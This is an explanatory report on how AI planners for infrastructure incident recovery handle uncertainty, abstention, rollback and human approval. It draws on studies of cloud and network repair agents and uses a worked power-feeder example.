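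Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. The average gap between predicted and actual success, measured across levels of confidence, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs equally, so it did not help to find the bad ones. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, but the sample was too small to be sure.

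The evidence from other tasks is also mixed. In a narrow case study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), stated confidence gave no useful indication of correctness for five of six models, and depended mainly on which model had answered. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that first teaches a model to use a wider spread of confidence values. The method improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. Operators who buy a finished model usually cannot retrain it, so they should compare its stated confidence with its results on their own exercises before relying on that confidence.

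Well-calibrated confidence in each step is not enough to show how likely the whole plan is to be right, because that also depends on how errors are linked. A plan of ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, has a 35% chance of being entirely right if the errors are independent. The chance is 90% if the errors always occur together, for example because every step relies on the same meter, and 0% if no two errors ever occur in the same plan. In tests with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that errors within a task were linked. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over whole tasks hid overconfidence that appeared late in them.

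### Comparing several drafts

Another approach is to have the model answer the same question several times. When a model is guessing, its answers often differ, so disagreement between them is a warning that it may not know. Five samples at each step of a twelve-step plan require sixty model calls, so Matsnev considers repeated sampling impractical for most interactive agents. It is sometimes practical in recovery planning, especially after a cyberattack.

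The software also needs a way to compare the drafts. "Separate the homes, then supply the hospital" and "open S8, close S7" describe the same operations in different words. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) compare predicted outcomes instead of wording. Their planner recovers computer networks after cyberattacks and chooses one action at a time.

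1. The model reads the logs, a description of the system and the actions taken so far, and proposes *N* candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, the model predicts how much time the recovery would still need after that action.
3. Software calculates how closely the predictions agree.
4. If they agree well enough, the planner selects the candidate with the shortest predicted remaining time. Otherwise it abstains.
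5. After abstaining, the planner obtains feedback on the action it would have selected, for example from a digital twin or a security expert. The feedback goes into the prompt, and the model proposes new candidates.

The loop continues until a set of candidates passes, or until someone stops it. Hammar and colleagues suggest stopping after 2 to 10 rounds.

Under one narrow definition, an action is hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time remaining until recovery, assuming the best possible actions follow. Patching a vulnerability that does not exist is one example. Shutting down a healthy server is another, because someone must later restore it.

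The measure of agreement, which they call consistency, is

λ = exp[−(β/*N*) · Σ (*T*ᵢ − *T̄*)²]

where *T*ᵢ is the predicted remaining time for candidate *i*, *T̄* is the average of the predictions, and β determines how heavily disagreement counts. Identical predictions give λ = 1, and widely scattered ones give a value near 0. In the tests there were three candidates, β was 0.9, and the planner abstained whenever λ was 0.9 or less.

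Suppose the model predicts that 4, 4 and 5 actions would remain. The average is 4.33, and the squared differences from it are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.44, which add up to 0.67. Then λ = exp(−0.9 × 0.67 / 3) = exp(−0.2) = 0.82. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so the planner abstains.

| Predicted remaining actions | Consistency | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 1.00 | select an action |
| 4, 4, 4.67 | 0.91 | select an action |
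| 4, 4, 5 | 0.82 | abstain |
| 10, 11, 12 | 0.55 | abstain |

The threshold is so strict that, if the predictions are whole numbers, the planner proceeds only when all three are equal. Hammar and colleagues give 10, 12 and 11 as an example of similar estimates, but these would fail the threshold. The formula also uses absolute differences, so a disagreement of one action counts the same whether four actions remain or forty.

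A larger problem is that the candidates may be actions with different effects. If one candidate is excellent and the other two are useless, the predictions might be 3, 6 and 6, which gives a consistency of 0.17. The planner then abstains, although it has found a good action. Three useless candidates with equal predictions would pass. Low consistency is therefore a reason to check the candidates more closely, but it doesn't prove that the planner has made a mistake.

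### What the tests found

Hammar and colleagues ran the planner on logs from 25 incidents in four public collections, including ransomware, denial-of-service attacks and intrusions. Its model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that they had trained further on incident response. They compared the planner with three much larger general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and the full DeepSeek-R1, all of which were old by late 2026. An incident counted as recovered once the plan had completed the same six stages *STAIR* uses, from containment to restoration.

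The planner's average "recovery time", measured in actions rather than minutes, was 12.02, against 16.21 for the next best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unplugging a network cable and rebuilding a server from a backup each count as one action, so a plan with a lower score could take longer to carry out. The score also excludes time spent drafting and waiting for feedback.

The comparison was probably unequal as well. When the planner abstained, it received a written explanation of why its preferred action would or would not work. The three general models seem to have produced their plans without such feedback. Hammar and colleagues describe none for them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 16.21 is identical to its average in an earlier paper by the same group, which used a method without this kind of feedback. A fair test of the benefit of abstention would give every model the same number of explanations.

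That earlier paper, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu's *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), tested a planner that used a similarly trained small model, looked up current threat information, and never abstained. The planner averaged 13.46. If the two tests are otherwise comparable, feedback and abstention account for at most about a third of the newer planner's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the lead would then come from the training and from lookahead, in which the model predicts the effects of its own actions.

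In the earlier planner, the model proposed three actions and simulated the rest of the recovery three times for each, writing both the later actions and their results. Software then chose the action with the shortest average simulated recovery. The evaluation measured recovery length by counting actions, with an action that included unnecessary steps counted as two. By this count, the average recovery length rose from 13.46 to 20.87 without the lookahead simulations, and to 25.68 without the extra training.

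Lookahead can work only if the model predicts consequences well enough. Hammar and colleagues prove that it will select a useful action, provided that at least one candidate is useful and

δ > 2η · *J* · (*J̃* + 1)

Here δ is the smallest reduction in remaining recovery time from any useful action, *J* is the longest expected recovery from any state, and *J̃* is the model's prediction of *J*. The error η is the largest total difference between the model's predicted probabilities for the next state and the true ones. The proof also assumes enough simulations to make the averages accurate. If every useful action saves at least one step and both *J* and *J̃* are 10, the condition becomes 1 > 220η, so η must be below about 0.0045, which is extremely demanding. Lookahead clearly helped in the tests, but this proof gives operators little practical assurance. Hammar and colleagues conclude that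 critical decisions still need human oversight.

Hammar and colleagues also measured the effect of abstention separately for the newer planner. The probability of a hallucinated action was 0.02 with abstention and 0.06 without it. The planner requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. An unnecessary request is harder to justify when it goes to the only engineer on shift than when it triggers a test in a digital twin, which mostly uses computing time.

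### What the guarantee means

The threshold of 0.9 comes from conformal calibration, a way to set a cut-off from past cases without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of candidates in which the planner would have selected a hallucinated action, and checked each by hand. They calculated the consistency of each set and, in effect, sorted the scores from lowest to highest. To accept at most a share κ of bad proposals, the planner uses the score at position

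*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − κ)⌉

as its threshold, where *n* is the number of past cases and the brackets mean rounding up. With *n* = 100 and κ = 0.05, the position is 96. If a new bad proposal comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 101 places among them. Only 5 of these places lie above the 96th score, so the planner accepts a new bad proposal with a probability of 5/101, or just under 5%.

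The formula also requires at least 19 examples of bad proposals for a limit of 5%, and at least 99 for a limit of 1%. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and the planner must always abstain. Few operators have had that many serious incidents, so most would have to take their examples from exercises and simulations.

The guarantee limits how often the planner accepts a bad proposal. An engineer looking at an accepted step needs to know something else, which is how likely that step is to be bad. If the planner accepts a share *a* of bad proposals and a share *g* of good ones, and a share *b* of all proposals is bad, then

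share of accepted proposals that are bad = *ab* / [*ab* + *g*(1 − *b*)]

Suppose the planner accepts 5% of bad proposals and 70% of good ones. The following invented figures are for 1,000 proposals.

| | 30% of proposals bad | 80% of proposals bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals accepted | 15 of 300 | 40 of 800 |
| Good proposals accepted | 490 of 700 | 140 of 200 |
| Share of accepted proposals that are bad | 3% | 22% |
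| Share of all proposals on which the planner abstains | 49.5% | 82% |

The guarantee holds equally in both columns, but an accepted step is about seven times as likely to be bad in the second. The first column might describe familiar faults, and the second an unfamiliar incident. Operators can't see the share of bad proposals during an outage, but they can count abstentions. If a planner that normally abstains on half of its proposals starts abstaining on four-fifths, operators should be more suspicious of the steps it still recommends.

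*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes another method, which directly controls the error rate among accepted answers, the number an engineer needs. That is a better target for recovery planning, although a threshold based on routine faults could still be wrong for a rare one.

All conformal methods depend on new cases resembling the old ones. The technical condition is exchangeability, which *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) defines as the joint distribution of the cases staying the same when their order changes. A storm that damages half the network, a new version of the language model, or a change in the context given to the model can break this condition. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a guarantee calibrated on a model answering alone can fail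 once the model is given other models' answers, even if the question is the same.

Feedback may cause a similar problem in the planner by Hammar and colleagues. They obtained the calibration cases by giving the model example incidents, but during planning the model also reads explanations of its earlier mistakes. The planner also gets several attempts. If the model produces three bad sets of candidates in a row, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 14%. These effects may help explain why abstention reduced hallucinated actions only from 6% to 2%, when a filter that stops 95% of bad proposals should leave far fewer. With only 25 incidents, however, the gap between the expected and actual reductions could have other causes.

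### Errors that every draft shares

Agreement between drafts cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose the planner reads only the maintenance database, which lists the L4 permit as closed. It may then propose "close S9" three times with the same predicted remaining time. Consistency is then 1, the highest possible value, even though the crew may still be on the line. A hundred more drafts based on the same record would also agree.

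Using several different models helps less than one might expect. Kaddour and colleagues had three models estimate their chances of success before starting each task. The models agreed on whether the attempt would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and their shared predictions were right more often (38%) but still usually wrong.

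Generating more candidates also helps less when they share errors. If 40% of a model's actions are bad and the errors are independent, three candidates will all be bad 6.4% of the time. If the model makes the same mistake each time, that figure stays at 40%. In 2025 tests by Hammar and colleagues, extra candidates reduced hallucinated actions more slowly than expected for independent errors. They attribute this to running too few simulations per candidate, but shared errors would produce the same pattern.

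A planner can detect some shared errors by comparing its predictions with what actually happens. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes a planner that predicts which security alerts will follow an action. If the real alerts differ markedly, a larger model, GPT-5.2, revises the account of what the attacker is doing, and the planner uses the revision to draft its next actions. This comparison improved the results less than training and lookahead did, perhaps because the test incidents typically needed only about five actions. The planner took 20 minutes on average to draft a five-action plan. Its alert predictions were weakest for normal activity, when alerts are false alarms without a pattern, so a mismatch does not always mean the diagnosis is wrong.

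In the feeder incident, the supervisor's phone call and the meter reading after S7 closes provide this kind of outside evidence. They are useful because they do not depend on the records the model used to write its draft.

### A flag with a break-even value

The planner can calculate a break-even value for the returning load, the point at which the load would make the step unsafe. This is more useful to the engineer than a confidence score. Let *f* be the factor by which the returning load exceeds its normal level. Substation B already carries 11 MW, and its transformer is rated at 22 MW.

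| Step | Load on the transformer right after switching | Within the rating if |
|---|---|---|
| Restore all of F1 by closing S7 | 11 + 8*f* | *f* is at most 1.375 |
| Restore only the hospital section, with S8 open | 11 + 3*f* | *f* is at most 3.66 |
| Close S8 after the hospital section has settled | 11 + 3 + 5*f* | *f* is at most 1.6 |

The estimate of 1.5 is above the break-even value of 1.375, so restoring F1 in one step fails. The staged plan passes, but its second stage has little margin. The engineer does not need to know *f* exactly to choose between the plans. Someone who expects 1.4 and someone who expects 1.55 would both reject the single step and accept the staged plan. An engineer who remembers a factor of 1.8 after a winter outage would leave S8 open. Lin and colleagues argue that an uncertainty estimate should help people decide whether intervening now would change the outcome.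 A break-even value does this more directly than "75% confident".

The break-even value also shows how one uncertainty affects another. Each additional megawatt on substation B lowers the limit for closing S8 by 0.2. If the substation's other customers draw 12 MW instead of 11, the limit drops to 1.4, which is below the estimate. For a larger network, software can find the same kind of limit by repeating the power-flow calculation with increasing values until a component exceeds its rating, and in either case the language model doesn't have to judge its own reliability.

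A complete flag for closing S8 might read:

- **Unknown:** how far the homes' load will exceed its normal level. The estimate is 1.5 times.
- **Safe up to:** 1.6 times, if substation B's other customers draw no more than 11 MW and the hospital section has settled at 3 MW.
- **Check:** read substation B's meter immediately after closing S7. A reading above 15.8 MW, with the other customers still at 11 MW, means that the hospital section has returned at more than 1.6 times its normal load.
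- **If so:** keep S8 open and ask the shift engineer for a new estimate for the homes.

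## When can an action be undone, and what should trigger it?

The meter reading after S7 closes shows how strongly the hospital's load returns, but no one can know what the homes will draw until S8 closes. If they draw too much, the shift engineer has very little time to respond, so the plan needs a fallback before anyone closes the switch. Many recovery steps have no exact reverse, so "undo the last step" is not a sufficient instruction.

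### Restoring, compensating and making safe

Staff can respond to a bad step in three ways. They can restore an earlier state, for example by reloading yesterday's configuration file on a server. They can take a compensating action, such as refunding a customer whom the software charged twice. Or they can bring the system to a different, safe state, for example by stopping a production line when a valve jams half open.

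*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A control-room log can meet at most the first requirement.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 software tools that AI agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they rated 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible. They class changes to physical equipment as hard to recover, because reversing them takes a person, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort. The ratings are rough. When one of the two reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were closer to irreversible.

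Even a successful restoration can erase other people's later work. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Reloading the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work every time. Similarly, if a control room reloaded its switch positions from 14:05, it would reverse every switch that other staff had moved since then. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's conversation back to an earlier point, but whether a change in the outside world can be reversed depends on the action. If a planner's conversation is cut back and the network is not, the planner's description of the network will be out of date.

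Physical actions often can't be undone, and operators can only compensate for the effects or bring the system to a safe condition. Opening a switch takes the voltage off a line almost at once, but it does not heal a worker who was touching the line or repair a damaged cable that caught fire. Reopening S9 therefore does not undo the harm of closing it while the crew is working on L4, so the permit check has to prevent S9 from being closed during that work.

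A compensating action can cause new harm. On 6 July 1988, a relief tanker driver put 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate, a treatment chemical, into the water supply at the Lowermoor works in Cornwall. He had tipped it into the wrong tank at the unmanned plant, according to BBC News' *Camelford water poisoning*. The polluted water reached an estimated 20,000 people. The UK Committee on Toxicity's *Report of the COT Subgroup on the Lowermoor Water Pollution Incident* (2012) describes how flushing the pipes to remove the chemical stirred up old sediment, which contaminated the water again with iron and manganese. A plan that lists "flush the mains" as its compensating action should therefore include a check for contaminants stirred up by the flushing.

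Putting a cooling valve back where it was does not return an overheated chemical reactor to its earlier temperature, because heat has built up and many reactions run faster when hot. Staff may have to stop the feed and cool at full capacity, which makes the reactor safe but can ruin the batch. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the safe condition is to be shut down with cooling still running, and switching everything off would be dangerous.

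A plan should therefore state which kind of reversal each step allows. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate desktop software, proposes a rollback screen that previews what the software would restore and marks the effects it cannot offset automatically. However, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that rollback of external effects is even rarer.

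### An agent that must not make things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a cloud repair system designed entirely around undoing actions. The system has four agents and lets language models repair failing cloud services without human approval.

- The detection agent watches alerts, logs and other measurements for a failure.
- The diagnosis agent locates the faulty component and looks for the cause.
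- The mitigation agent drafts a repair, breaks it into commands and runs them.
- The undo agent reverses those commands if the repair has not worked.

Detection and diagnosis can only read the system. Fixed code, not a model, decides which agent runs next.

The safety rule, Transactional No-Regression, starts from a score for how bad a state *s* is:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ · |*A*| + *w*₂ · |*V*| + *w*₃ · |*L*|

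Here |*A*| is the number of alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service commitments, |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. A complete crash scores infinity. The mitigation agent groups its commands into a transaction. It records the state, runs the commands and recalculates the score. The changes stay if the score is no higher than before; otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

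The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

1. Only one agent that can change the system runs at a time.
2. Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
3. A transaction contains at most *K* commands. Chen and colleagues set *K* to 20.

To prove this, let *b* be the score when the failure is detected. Reading does not change the score. A transaction that the system keeps leaves the score the same or lower, and undoing a transaction returns the score to its value before the transaction. The score between transactions therefore never exceeds *b*, whatever the agents do.

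Within a transaction, the score can rise. In one illustration by Chen and colleagues, a repair with a faulty software image takes the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. Customers would have experienced the 30, although the formal record shows only the 15 before and after. The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent changes it. A real outage can worsen on its own, as when a second transformer tripped at North Hyde shortly after the first.

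Adding everything into one score can also hide a threat to physical equipment. Suppose a control room gives each alert and each broken commitment a weight of 1. While the homes are dark, there is one of each, so the score is 2. After S8 closes, the only alert is for an overloaded transformer, and the score falls to 1. The rule would keep the step while the transformer overheats. A physical limit should be a separate condition that no improvement elsewhere can outweigh.

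The undo mechanism requires every permitted command to have a reverse. The software refuses destructive commands, such as deleting a whole group of resources, and replaces some others with reversible ones, so that "delete this file" becomes "move it to a backup volume". Before each change, it adds the action and the earlier state of the affected resource to a stack. The undo agent then reverses the changes in the stack from newest to oldest, without using its own judgement. This method suits modern cloud platforms, where engineers declare the state they want and the platform brings the system to it, so undoing a change mostly means declaring the old state again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult where applications hold their own data or affect outside systems.

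They tested the system on two sets of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The model was the older GPT-4o.

| Share of failures repaired | AIOpsLab (13 failures) | ITBench (18 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Best other agent with GPT-4o | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS, one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS, repeated attempts without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, repeated attempts with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |

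On AIOpsLab, the system repaired nine failures with undo and three without it. Without undo, each new attempt started with whatever damage the last one had left. On ITBench, undo made no difference to the number repaired. The system repaired eight of the ITBench failures by restarting the affected components, which worked because the faults injected by the test did not survive a restart, although real configuration errors usually do.

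Even the AIOpsLab result is less certain than it looks, because each failure counts for almost 8 percentage points. The 69.2% was also the best result among five settings for the model's randomness, and the other four gave between 33.3% and 56.4%. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that an agent which keeps trying needs to clean up between attempts. *STRATUS* also took 13.5 minutes per failure on AIOpsLab, against under four for the next best agent, and it needed at least one retry in over 80% of cases. A failed attempt does little harm in a test cloud, but on a power network, trying one switch after another would turn customers' supply on and off.

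*POLAR* (2026) criticises this kind of rollback because the steps for undoing an action come from a record of what the agent has done, so nobody can audit them until after execution. This matters in a control room, where an engineer who approves "close S8" should see at the same time what will happen if it goes wrong.

### Scoring the way back in advance

Before an action is taken, software can estimate how much harm the action might do and how easily staff could reverse it. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built GuardedAct, which does this for cloud services. A language model proposes repairs from a list of five typed actions, and a digital twin simulates each one. From the simulation, the software calculates the blast radius *B*, which adds up the services within three links of the target that the action might degrade, weighted by their traffic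 and by how long the degradation would last.

The rollback confidence of an action *a* is then

*RC*(*a*) = 1 − [*B*(*a*) / *B*ₘₐₓ] · [1 − *r*(*a*)]

where *B*ₘₐₓ is the largest blast radius among the candidates in the current incident, and *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easy that type of action is to undo. Cai and colleagues set *r* from 30 past recoveries that they had labelled by hand. If the confidence is at least 0.6, the action runs automatically. Otherwise a person reviews it. The formula gives each type of action a different allowance.

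| Action | *r* | Runs automatically if its blast radius is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier configuration | 0.90 | any size |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% of the largest |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% of the largest |
| Drain traffic | 0.20 | 50% of the largest |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of the largest |

Dividing by the largest blast radius is a weakness because it makes an action's score depend on the alternatives. For example, a restart with a blast radius of 2 scores 0.55 and goes to a person if the worst candidate has a radius of 4. If the model also proposes an action with a radius of 10, the same restart scores 0.82 and runs automatically, although it is no safer. An operator would do better to divide by a fixed value that engineers agreed on in advance.

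Cai and colleagues injected each of five kinds of fault 100 times into a test application with 30 small components. They defined collateral damage as the share of previously healthy services that the repair degraded.

| | Recovered within 5 minutes | Collateral damage | Successful rollbacks | Actions sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 55% | 0% |
| Fixed rules, no model | 66.0% | 19.8% | 62% | 0% |
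| Five typed actions, no simulation | 78.0% | 14.2% | 70% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% | 35% |

The list of typed actions alone accounts for more than half of the drop in collateral damage from 25.6% to 5.2%. Achieving the rest meant sending about a third of the actions to people. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to under 2%, but it also increased the share sent to people from 5% to 80% and lowered recovery from 94% to 65%. Recovery took 61 seconds on average, which leaves a real engineer hardly any time to read a proposal, let alone question it. The figures come from one small application and five faults, so they are better evidence of the general trade-off than of where an operator should set the threshold.

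One in ten rollbacks still failed, so a plan for physical equipment also needs a fallback for when a rollback fails.

### When nobody knows whether the step happened

Suppose the control room sends "close S7" and the communications link fails before the confirmation arrives. The switch may have closed, or the command may never have reached it. The screen looks the same in both cases, but the hospital has power only if the switch closed.

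*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle this in simulated business software, such as payment and messaging systems. Two recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of runs when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost and the software simply resent the request, the models recovered in only 21% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Duplicate effects, such as charging a customer twice, occurred in 58% of all runs.

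A standard remedy is to attach an identifier to each request, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. This raised recovery to only 33%, because three of the twelve services recognised the identifiers. When Sah and colleagues made all twelve services recognise them, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. A better planner cannot provide this protection, because it has to be built into the receiving equipment.

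The moment of the failure also affects what helps. Sah and colleagues compared three moments on the four tasks that allowed it.

| Recovery method | Failure before the change | Failure partway through | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Send again with an identifier | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the state first, then send if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

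Checking first is clearly the best general habit, although Sah and colleagues added this method after their main study. Checking still failed in most cases where the change had stopped partway, sometimes because the agent could detect a problem but had no permitted action to fix it. A similar failure on a power line is a three-phase switch that closes on two phases and sticks on the third. Sending "close" again may achieve nothing, so the plan has to call for a field crew.

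Not all physical commands are safe to repeat. A second "close S7" is harmless because a closed switch stays closed, but a second "add 20 litres of chlorine" doubles the dose. Plans, including their rollback steps, should therefore describe the state to reach, such as "bring chlorine to 0.5 milligrams per litre", rather than an amount to add. If the confirmation of "open S8" goes missing, the engineer can check substation B's meter, where the reading will drop by several megawatts if the switch has opened.

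### When later steps depend on the one to be undone

A step that was easy to reverse at first may become impossible to reverse safely because of what others have done since. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. One subtask finds times when everyone is free, and another sends invitations. The assistant then detects that the list of free times came from an outdated calendar. It can easily rerun the search, but the invitations have already gone out, and they may name a time that isn't on the new list.

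*DART* checks for this before any rollback. It first identifies exactly which run of which subtask failed and looks up that subtask's saved states. It rules out a saved state if returning to it would remove results that a completed later subtask has used, or would mean going back past an irreversible effect. It then picks the latest remaining state. If none remains, it reruns the whole task instead of rolling back part of it.

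In three groups of tasks, going back to the start of the failed subtask never worked when later work depended on it. Rerunning everything worked but repeated a median of 16 to 29 steps, while *DART* succeeded by repeating one or two. In a wider audit of 47 recoveries, *DART* allowed 35 and blocked 12, and Yang and colleagues found no mistakes in either set of decisions. Finding no errors in the 35 allowed recoveries is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%. People had to specify the dependencies and permitted rollback points beforehand, and the tests covered only failures that gave an explicit signal.

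Software can often rerun a whole task from the start, but control room operators can't, because they can't return the whole network to an earlier state. When a partial rollback is unsafe, the remaining option is to move the system to a safe condition, which the plan must specify.

In the feeder incident, the dependent step may happen outside the control room. Once S7 closes and the hospital has mains power, its staff may shut down their backup generators. Opening S7 an hour later would then leave wards without power until someone restarted the generators, so it would not restore the hospital's earlier state, when the generators were running. The network diagram does not show whether the generators are running, so the plan should include a request that the hospital keep them ready and phone before taking them off standby.

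### A rollback rule for S8

A complete rollback condition specifies six things: a measured quantity, a limit, how long the reading must stay past the limit, the action to take, the person responsible, and the point after which rollback is impossible. If one is missing, someone has to decide it during the emergency.

The condition for closing S8 is just as important. After restoring the hospital section, staff wait until its load has settled, which the plan can define as a reading of no more than 14.2 MW at substation B for ten minutes. If the load has not settled, S8 is still open, so there is nothing to roll back and staff should keep waiting. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to interrupt an agent, including rollback, pausing, postponing and asking a person.

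Once S8 has closed, the following rule applies.

| Part | Rule for S8 |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | load on substation B's transformer |
| Limit | 22 MW |
| Duration | above the limit for 60 seconds |
| Action | reopen S8 and leave S7 closed |
| Person responsible | the shift engineer, who watches the meter and gives the command |
| Point of no return | the transformer's own protection trips; reopening S8 then no longer saves the supply to the hospital and substation B's other customers |

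Shi and colleagues never let the total load on the feeders exceed the transformer's rating in their restoration model, which makes sense for a calculation done in advance. A live meter also picks up the surge when motors start. Requiring a breach to last sixty seconds filters out that surge but still catches the longer-lasting heating demand. The plan should also specify what happens if the meter stops sending readings. The cautious choice is to treat a minute without fresh data as a breach, because a frozen display could hide an overload.

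Suppose the homes return at 1.8 times their normal load and push the transformer to 23 MW. After 60 seconds the engineer reopens S8, and the load drops back to 14 MW. The hospital keeps its supply and the transformer is safe, but the homes lose their lights and heating again.

The plan should state, next to the rule, that the rollback disconnects the whole residential section and roughly how long the second outage will last, so that the engineer who approves closing S8 knows both. The second outage could be long. Trying again at once would probably cause the same overload, so the second attempt has to wait until substation B's other customers draw 1 MW less, which may not happen until late evening. By then the houses will be colder, and their heating may run for longer. *Stochastic Crew Placement for Winter Storm Restoration of Rural Distribution Feeders* uses the same extra heating demand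 for every house however long the outage lasted, so a planner with that model would not predict the difference.

Warning that undoing the step would cause a second outage also gives the control room a reason to ask, before S8 closes, whether the transformer's owner will approve a higher limit for a short time. The overload in this example is less than 5% of the rating and would shrink as the homes warm up, so a higher limit might prevent that outage.

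The rule must also cover a switch that does not respond. If S8 sticks, the only way to shed the load is to open S7, which also cuts off the hospital. The hospital should therefore keep its generators ready until the homes' load has also settled.

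## Who should approve a plan, and what must the record show?

Several people must agree to the plan for F1. The shift engineer may approve switching, but only the transformer's owner can allow a short overload, only the supervisor can report the L4 crew clear, and only the hospital can decide when its generators go off standby. An operator must also decide in advance which actions the planner may only suggest, which it may carry out once someone agrees, and which, if any, it may carry out alone.

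### From advice to automatic execution

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, divide authority into five levels. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, defines the levels for cloud incidents, but they also fit the feeder example.

| Level | Division of work | Closing S7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People investigate, decide and act | The engineer works from the diagram and the playbook |
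| 1, assisted | Software investigates and suggests; people decide and act | The planner suggests the step; the engineer gives the command |
| 2, partial autonomy | Software also acts, once a person approves | The engineer approves; software sends the command |
| 3, high autonomy | Software decides and acts alone in defined cases | Software closes S7 if every check passes |
| 4, full autonomy | Software plans a whole recovery and revises it on the way | Software restores both feeders and changes the plan as needed |

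Google's incident agent works at level 2 for critical operations and at level 3 for minor incidents. During an incident, the agent sends each request to a separate control program, which assesses the risk under current conditions. If the risk is high or the system is in an unusual state, the program downgrades the request from level 3 to level 2 and asks an engineer. Engineers can also use a stop button to pause every agent action in progress or withdraw level 3 everywhere.

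Assigning a level to each action makes more sense than assigning one to the whole planner. Closing S9 belongs at level 1 while anyone might be on L4, but closing S7 could be at level 2. Reopening S8 after 60 seconds above 22 MW could be fully automatic, because engineers have already fixed the limit and the response, but an ordinary controller can apply that rule without a language model. A model adds less as the operator defines the limits for automatic action more exactly.

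Agents in use today mostly work at the lower levels. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a transmission control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves them in full control. The description does not suggest that it uses a language model. In a wider survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 68% of deployed agents carry out fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes.

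### Can people keep pace?

Some builders of cloud agents doubt that people can continue to approve every action. Chen and colleagues, whose STRATUS agents repair services without approval, argue that current human-in-the-loop practice "can hardly keep up" with the scale of modern clouds. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI-written code to quadruple the number of software changes, and warn that engineers reviewing code line by line would then tire and approve changes without properly checking them. They want engineers to approve designs and policies instead, and consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that cannot scale.

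These arguments depend on how many proposals need approval. A large cloud company deals with thousands of incidents, whereas a control room with one failed transformer has only a few switching steps to approve. The arguments are stronger when a storm causes hundreds of faults in one night, because a single engineer could face more proposals than anyone can read.

Tools that only give advice can also save much of the time. When Google gave its engineers a suggested cause and ways to verify it, the average time to bring an incident under control fell by 10% in a controlled comparison. Google also reports a reduction of about 44% from dashboards that gather the evidence for each incident. People could still make every decision in both cases. Both figures are Google's own.

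People are also responsible for the outcome, and they can find out things that no record contains. The shift engineer can phone the L4 supervisor, or may remember that S8 stuck last winter. A reviewer can improve the result even when the model is better at the task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a legal study, unassisted people did worse than an AI assistant on every requirement checked, but people working with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a test, with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors.

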